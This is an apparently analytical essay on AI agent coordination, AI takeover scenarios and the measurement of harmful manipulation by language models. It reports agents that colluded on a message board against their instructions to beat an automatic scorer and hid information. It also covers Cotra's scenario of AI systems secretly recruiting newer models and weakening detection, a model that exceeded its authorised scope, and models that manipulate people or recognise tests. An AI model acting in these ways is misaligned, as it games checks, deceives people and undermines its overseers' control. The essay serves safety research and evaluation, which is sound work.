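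Similarity alone is not enough for agents to cooperate. In Diplomacy, copies of Cicero had opposing aims and rarely persuaded one another. The allies in July did not all have the same problem, either. Cotra says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that some agents on the board had solvable tasks, and that one of them confirmed a discovery for the rest. She also describes a later episode, from OpenAI's own report, in which agents based on a different model found the old board on 19 July and built on the work there. Most of the original group had stopped running by then, and the new agents joined the work through its written notes.

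Another explanation for the cooperation is training. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have read messages on the board as instructions. KAM1196A's reasoning included the line "We should obey collective", which sounds more like obedience than agreement. If training was the main cause, models from other developers might respond differently, and a recruiter would again need some skill to persuade them.

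Researchers could separate these explanations by giving agents from several developers access to one board, with matching tasks in some groups and conflicting tasks in others. If agents helped one another only when their tasks matched, shared goals would be the main reason they cooperated. The habit of cooperating would matter more if they helped whoever asked, and in neither case would the recruiter need to be charming.

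### Moltbook, where agents had little to do together

Bringing AI agents together does not by itself produce a coalition, as Moltbook shows. Moltbook is a social network that became popular in early 2026, where AI agents post, comment and vote while people mostly watch. Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) puts the number of registered agents at over two million.

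*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that short chains of contact linked Moltbook's users, as on human networks. But it described their engagement as "fast but shallow", based on how threads developed and how often agents replied to each other, and found that many posts followed templates or duplicated other posts. It concludes that Moltbook was either a thin imitation of human social media or a form of social behaviour very different from ours. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions.

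It is unclear how much of this the agents did on their own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* assumes that no humans took part in the exchanges. *Let There Be Claws* is more cautious, because early reports suggested that the site did little or nothing to check whether a person was running an account. It adds that public posts alone cannot show how much came from human prompting. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz whose title calls Moltbook "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control".

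The agents on Moltbook had far more potential allies than the July agents did, but no common problem to solve. This supports the idea that shared goals matter more than contact. But the comparison is loose, because the July agents ran on newer models that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and nobody could read the private reasoning of Moltbook's agents on a similar scale.

### How far to trust the investigation

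OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact any nonpublic information. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six closely follow questions the investigators had published earlier, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so many of the published examples are paraphrases.

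The investigators could not run the main model, so they could not test whether the agents would still cooperate if one condition changed, such as the instructions or the number of impossible tasks. How the model's behaviour arose in training was out of scope. The investigators acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Some readers argued that OpenAI had so much control that nobody should call the investigation independent.

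Three people could not read nearly all the material, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These analysis agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which Wijk and colleagues warn may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. The counts of messages and participants are fairly reliable, since the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. The motives of the agents in the transcripts are much less certain, and the case for shared goals partly depends on them.

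### Cotra's reading and its critics

Cotra was surprised by the scale of the cooperation and by how much the agents would risk for one another. She judged the incident to be more than halfway from the AI cheating publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. The takeover she has in mind would begin inside an AI company. In August 2026, she thought leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside such a company within six months, which could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it.

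In Cotra's scenario, the first allies are other AI systems. The company's staff keep supplying computers because they don't know what is happening, whereas in Karnofsky's scenario the AIs needed people to rent servers and buy buildings. Cotra's agents would have to deceive people, but they wouldn't have to recruit any until much later, if at all.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that humans are much worse than AI systems at coordinating. The July agents organised themselves faster than a group of human strangers could. But nobody compared them with people on the same task, and they did not find a general way past the scorer during the period investigated. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

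Other critics think that such accounts make the agents sound too much like people. Breunig complains in *Who Taught the Models to Do That?* that media coverage exaggerates the models' agency and hides the role of the people who trained and tested them. One reader of Cotra's assessment suggested that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their task, and that communicating and hiding information were useful ways to do it. This explanation doesn't assume that the agents were loyal to a group. If it is right, hundreds of agents still cooperated against their instructions, but for reasons that developers can change, such as impossible tasks and training that rewards persistence regardless of the consequences.

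Cotra's "halfway" is also hard to assess because there is no scale for measuring it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven of the attack's main coordinators, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Activity then fell sharply. The agents had made little effort to hide from people, but a takeover would require them to stay hidden for months. Cotra replies that they could easily have hidden if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of an automatic scorer. The July evidence doesn't show whether this is true, because almost none of the agents tried to hide from people.

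## Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation, and what others measure

The July agents needed little persuasion to help one another, so a test of how well a model persuades people might not have predicted what they did. But most accounts of AI manipulation are about models manipulating people, and Google DeepMind has a formal threshold for models that become dangerously good at it. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own thresholds in 2025. Other tests measure how often a model tries to manipulate someone, whether or not it succeeds.

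### The wording and what follows from it

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the level for manipulation that September in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. Under version 3.1, published in April 2026, a model reaches "harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory)" if it is manipulative enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen over the course of people's interactions with the model, and must be reasonably expected to result in additional harm "at severe scale". Google compares this harm with a world without generative AI, but gives no figure for how large a change must be to count as substantial.

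The consequences come in stages:

1. Before a new model's first release outside the company, Google tests it against an alert threshold set slightly below the critical level.
2. If the model crosses the alert threshold, Google works out how close it is to the critical level and plans a response. It may also decide that the model is still far away and move the alert threshold.
3. For a model that reaches the critical level, Google recommends "security level 2+" to stop anyone stealing or altering its weights. This includes protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, but not the stricter measures that Google recommends for models that can automate AI research.
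4. Google develops safeguards, such as monitoring and account bans, and writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. An internal governance body has to accept that argument before the model's release.

Reaching the level therefore doesn't stop Google from developing the model or using it internally. Google may also treat a competitor's equally capable model with weaker safeguards as a reason to release its own, since the release would then add little risk.

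Google justifies the moderate security level by arguing that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. That is plausible for a mass campaign, which journalists and rival campaigners can expose while it is still running. It is less convincing when the target is the data-centre technician, who has to open a port only once.

The level also fits Bostrom's gatekeeper scenario poorly. Google classes manipulation as a misuse risk, in which a person uses the model to harm others, and requires the safeguards only for releases outside the company. A system that manipulated Google's own engineers for its own ends would fall under a separate level, for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches that level if it understands its circumstances, and can get around basic oversight, well enough that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control. The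 definition doesn't mention persuasion, though persuading an engineer could be one way around oversight.

The stealth level is one of the "tracked" levels Google uses to flag significant but less than severe harm. Google has no tracked level for manipulation, only a threshold set at severe harm. That could be too late in a case like the invented example of secret recruitment, where most of the danger arrived while the recruiter was still mediocre.

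### Policies, investments and supplements

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind Google's tests. The researchers ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India.

Each participant gave an initial view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards with arguments that favoured one side. The rest had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. In about half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In the others, they told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. Participants then gave their view again and had two chances to act on it.

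The policy experiments were about national issues, such as farm subsidies in India. Participants could sign a petition that matched their final opinion and donate part of a bonus (£3 in Britain) to a campaign group that shared it. In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see an adviser about investing their own money the same way, and stake a real £1 bonus on their plan. They believed the stake might double, keep its value or halve. In the health experiments, participants chose between two food supplements, one of which worked better but had a higher risk of side effects. They could ask to see a health adviser or give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

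The researchers counted two kinds of belief change. People who began on the other side flipped if they crossed the midpoint of 50, and people who already agreed or were neutral could become more convinced. A move from 49 to 51 therefore counted as a flip, but a much larger move from 5 to 45 did not. This makes the results hard to compare with those of Hackenburg and colleagues, who measured shifts in percentage points in debates and fundraising.

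The results were odds ratios comparing the model with the cards. If 20% of people flipped after reading the cards and a third flipped after talking to the model (invented figures), the odds would be 0.25 and 0.5, so the odds ratio would be 2. A rise from 1% to 2% would give almost the same ratio, so the ratio alone doesn't show how many people a model could sway.

### How often Gemini manipulated, and how well it worked

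To measure how often the model manipulated people, Akbulut and colleagues counted eight tactics in its replies: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, turning people against an outside group, making them doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. They used a second language model to do the counting. They had compared its judgements with 5,401 human annotations, all from policy conversations, so they counted tactics only in those conversations.

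At least one manipulative tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they did not. If each reply were independent, 84% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one tactic with such instructions, and 37% would without them. The true shares are probably lower, because manipulative replies would tend to cluster in the same conversations.

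Gemini also had a hidden goal in the conversations that produced the 8.8% figure, so the figure doesn't show how often it manipulates people when nobody has given it one. The researchers nevertheless call the figure a measure of propensity.

More manipulation did not reliably mean more success. These are the statistically significant differences:

| Subject | Became more convinced | Changed sides | Signed or asked for advice | Committed money |
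|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Both versions of the AI beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | None |
| Finance | Both beat the cards, and the manipulative version did best | Both beat the cards | None | Both beat the cards |
| Health | The version without manipulation instructions did worse than the cards | The manipulative version did best | None | None |

The instruction to manipulate gave a clear advantage in only two of the twelve comparisons. In the policy experiments, it more than tripled the share of manipulative replies but made no detectable difference to any outcome. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a model's propensity to manipulate does not reliably predict its success, and that developers have to test the two separately. The experiment by Shen and colleagues with GPT-4o also supports this conclusion.

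People were less likely to move in the direction the model was pushing in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when the model attacked an outside group or made them doubt their surroundings. This doesn't prove that fear backfires, since the model may have appealed to fear because someone was already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested.

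The evidence that the two measures diverge is also limited, because the model had its greatest success in finance, where nobody counted its tactics. The measure of success also includes fair persuasion, so a model that won people over with accurate facts would score as well as one that frightened them. The experiments therefore show how persuasive a model with a hidden goal can be, but give only indirect evidence of how much of that persuasion comes from manipulation.

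The results on money bear more directly on recruitment. Gemini changed opinions on policy and got more people to sign a petition, but it didn't clearly increase donations to the cause, and it didn't get more people to give up a bonus for a supplement. It changed what people did with their money only in the finance task, where they expected to profit. Claude increased donations considerably in the fundraising experiment, but it asked for the donation itself, whereas Gemini argued about a policy and the request for money came afterwards. Changing someone's mind may therefore do little to make them donate unless somebody also tries to persuade them to give.

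On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely than participants in the other countries to take both kinds of action, although they were less likely to become more convinced. India differed significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer that tested only British and American volunteers could misjudge the risk for a large share of its users.

### Limits that ethics imposes

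Each participant had one text conversation with one model, about matters in which they had little to lose. The experiments did not cover groups, voice, video, companionship, romance, or the use of a model to write propaganda for other people to spread. They also did not include human persuaders, so the results don't show whether Gemini was more manipulative than a salesperson would have been. Gemini may have outperformed the cards partly because people can ask questions in a conversation.

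King (2026) adds in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. She writes that Google is exploring ethical ways to test higher-stakes situations, including those that involve deeply held personal beliefs, and plans to study audio, video and agents.

Even after that work, Google will have to extrapolate from petitions and one-pound stakes to harms such as the loss of somebody's savings or a manipulated election. Its threshold refers to severe harm, which no ethical experiment can cause, and nobody has shown how well such an extrapolation works. A model that gets 5% more people to sign a harmless petition might be no better than a leaflet at getting them to do something they will regret, or it might be much better if it had months to learn what they were afraid of.

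### The results for Gemini 4 Argon

Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro, the model in these experiments, had reached none of the company's critical levels. The latest results are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which devotes about fifteen pages to harmful manipulation and includes tests by outside organisations.

The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's summary of the whole assessment, which says that Google cannot rule out that Argon, without safeguards, is approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons information, and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Harmful manipulation is not on that list, which suggests that Google considers Argon further from the manipulation level than from the others.

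Even so, a model that could evade oversight might need less persuasive skill than Bostrom's system, because it could avoid some of the people whose approval it would otherwise need. The stealth result may therefore matter more than the manipulation result for threat models in which a system acts for itself.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the European code

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Persuasion had been one of the framework's four risk categories since 2023, and OpenAI had rated several of its models, including GPT-4o, as medium risk in that category. The revised framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations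 of misuse.

This position is partly reasonable. Most persuasion works slowly, opinions can change back, and the effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had largely faded within ten months. Account bans and investigations also suit influence campaigns, which leave many traces because they need many conversations. They are much less suited to a system that needs to persuade only three officials. People who have acted on bad advice also cannot always undo what they did.

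The European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should always assess, along with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This risk covers distorting people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personal targeting, especially in conversations of several turns. The code includes people who make high-stakes decisions as possible targets, alongside large populations, so it is closer to the gatekeeper route than Google's wording is. The code is voluntary, but by signing it OpenAI committed to assessing a risk that its own framework no longer tracks.

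The EU's AI Act is narrower, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, because it bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. They argue that developers need a broader standard before releasing a model. A developer can observe a model's tactics in advance, but usually can't know how much harm those tactics will do.

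Anthropic said in its October 2024 scaling policy that it recognised the risks of highly persuasive models but did not think the capability was understood well enough for a formal commitment. It had published an experiment on persuasiveness earlier that year. Its later safety reports focus more on how its models behave. For example, the Claude Sonnet 4.5 report (September 2025) covers deception and flattery of users in simulated conversations. Elon Musk's company xAI takes an approach closer to Google's. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) treats harmful manipulation as one of three dangerous capabilities to assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

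These choices partly reflect different views of what would go wrong. A company that mainly fears propagandists will rely on policing its users, while one that fears a model with its own aims has more reason to watch how the model treats people when nobody has asked it to manipulate them.

### Tests in which no person is persuaded

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so many developers and researchers replace the people with language models. In version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from February 2026, the newer models had to persuade the simulated voter described earlier.

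Other benchmarks look only at what the model writes. Akbulut and colleagues list several, including DarkBench, which checks for flattery and for tricks to keep people using a product, and PersuSafety, which tests whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks. The research organisation FAR.AI measures how often models try to persuade someone of extreme views. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025, four leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus, almost always tried when the topic was a controversy or conspiracy theory, and less often when it was plainly harmful. In the later retest, GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had worsened.

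Such tests are quick to repeat for each new model and useful for finding models that will help a propagandist, but they can't show whether those models are persuasive. Simulating the target can also change how the model behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated ones, Gemini gave manipulative replies more often, whether or not it was told to manipulate. They think the simulated participants behaved differently from real people. A benchmark based on simulated users might therefore exaggerate how often a model manipulates people.

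### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Both the propensity to manipulate and the ability to succeed affect the number of people who come to harm. In the simplest case,

successful manipulations = conversations × share with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose two models each hold a million conversations. The first attempts manipulation in 1 conversation out of 10,000 and succeeds 20% of the time, which makes 20 successes. The second attempts it in 1 out of 100 and succeeds 2% of the time, which makes 200. The second model does ten times as much damage, but a test of persuasive skill alone would rank the first as more dangerous.

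However, propensity is much easier to change than capability. A few sentences of instructions raised Gemini's rate of manipulative replies from 8.8% to 30.3%. A low rate is reassuring about ordinary use, but less so about a user who wants a manipulative model, and even less about one who has stolen the weights and can retrain it. Google therefore reasonably bases its level for misuse on capability. For the risk that a system will act on its own, propensity matters at least as much, because a highly persuasive system that never tries to manipulate anyone does no harm of this kind.

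OpenAI's most notable recent decision of this sort concerned propensity. In late September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope of what it was authorised to do. The reported reason did not involve persuasion. A model that exceeds its instructions can cause harm with hacking skills alone, as the attack on Hugging Face had shown two months earlier. The case shows that a developer can act on a warning about conduct without a threshold for manipulation or evidence that the model would persuade anyone.

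### Four requirements for a warning sign

A useful warning sign has to appear early enough for someone to act before the harm occurs, but it can also appear too early. AI systems already persuade strangers better than expert humans do in short text conversations, so another high score on that measure would add little information.

The harm also has to depend on the ability in question, and whether it does varies with the route to harm. A mass campaign needs a model that can shift opinions a little in many conversations, whereas a secret recruiter needs people who will act, stay loyal and keep quiet.

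If a route depends on influencing people, the test has to measure an effect on people. In MindGames, when o3 had to ask its targets what they wanted, it did far better against humans than against the scripted target, so testing on a substitute for people can get even the rough size of an effect wrong. If the intended allies are other AI agents, as in July, AI agents are the right test subjects.

Finally, the model should not be able to hide the ability easily. A system that recognises a test can hold back, and thezvi reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than its predecessors, though it is unclear how much this affects the results. In Google's report, the chapter on weapons has a section on deliberate underperformance, but the chapter on manipulation has no section under that heading. A model that persuades thousands of people has shown that it can, but a low score is harder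 to interpret because the model may have been unable or unwilling to persuade. Testing with human participants doesn't solve this problem, because the model can still guess that it is in an experiment.

The table applies these requirements to the main tests:

| Test | Appears before the harm | Harm depends on it | Measured on people | Hard to hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's experiments with Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | For mass campaigns | Yes | No |
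| Contests with debaters and fundraisers | Yes, but AI already wins | For mass campaigns | Yes | No |
| MindGames with hidden wishes | Yes | For strangers who give little away | Yes, in two of three experiments | No |
| Week-long trust experiment | Yes | For secret allies | Yes, but only 22 | No |
| One model persuading another | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| Attempts to persuade on extreme topics | Yes | Only if nobody changes the model's instructions | No | No |
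| Astra's conduct in internal tests | Yes, if staff catch it before release | If the system acts on its own | No | Partly |

None of them meets all four. The last row is marked "Partly" because a long task with tools gives a model many opportunities to slip up, and staff can check its record of actions against its instructions. A model that knows it is being observed could still behave well until it is released.

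### Few tests come close to recruitment

Google DeepMind came closest to measuring recruitment in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024), which tested the first generation of Gemini models on paid volunteers. In one test, the model tried to build rapport by acting as a friend. In others, it posed as a helpful assistant while trying to get the person to click on a suspicious link, look up an email address or run a piece of code. The researchers found no strong dangerous capabilities, but saw early warning signs. The models are long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The tasks remain more relevant, because running code for a chatbot is much more like opening a port than like moving a slider from 50 to 58.

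The request to install an app in the week-long experiment was similar, and the requests to donate or sign petitions were loosely similar. But these requests were small, legal and usually made only once. Nobody had to keep a secret, come back for a riskier job or bring in a friend. The tests also didn't measure how many people would have reported the request, although for secret recruitment that number matters as much as the success rate. Researchers could easily measure it by giving participants a visible way to report the conversation and counting how many use it.
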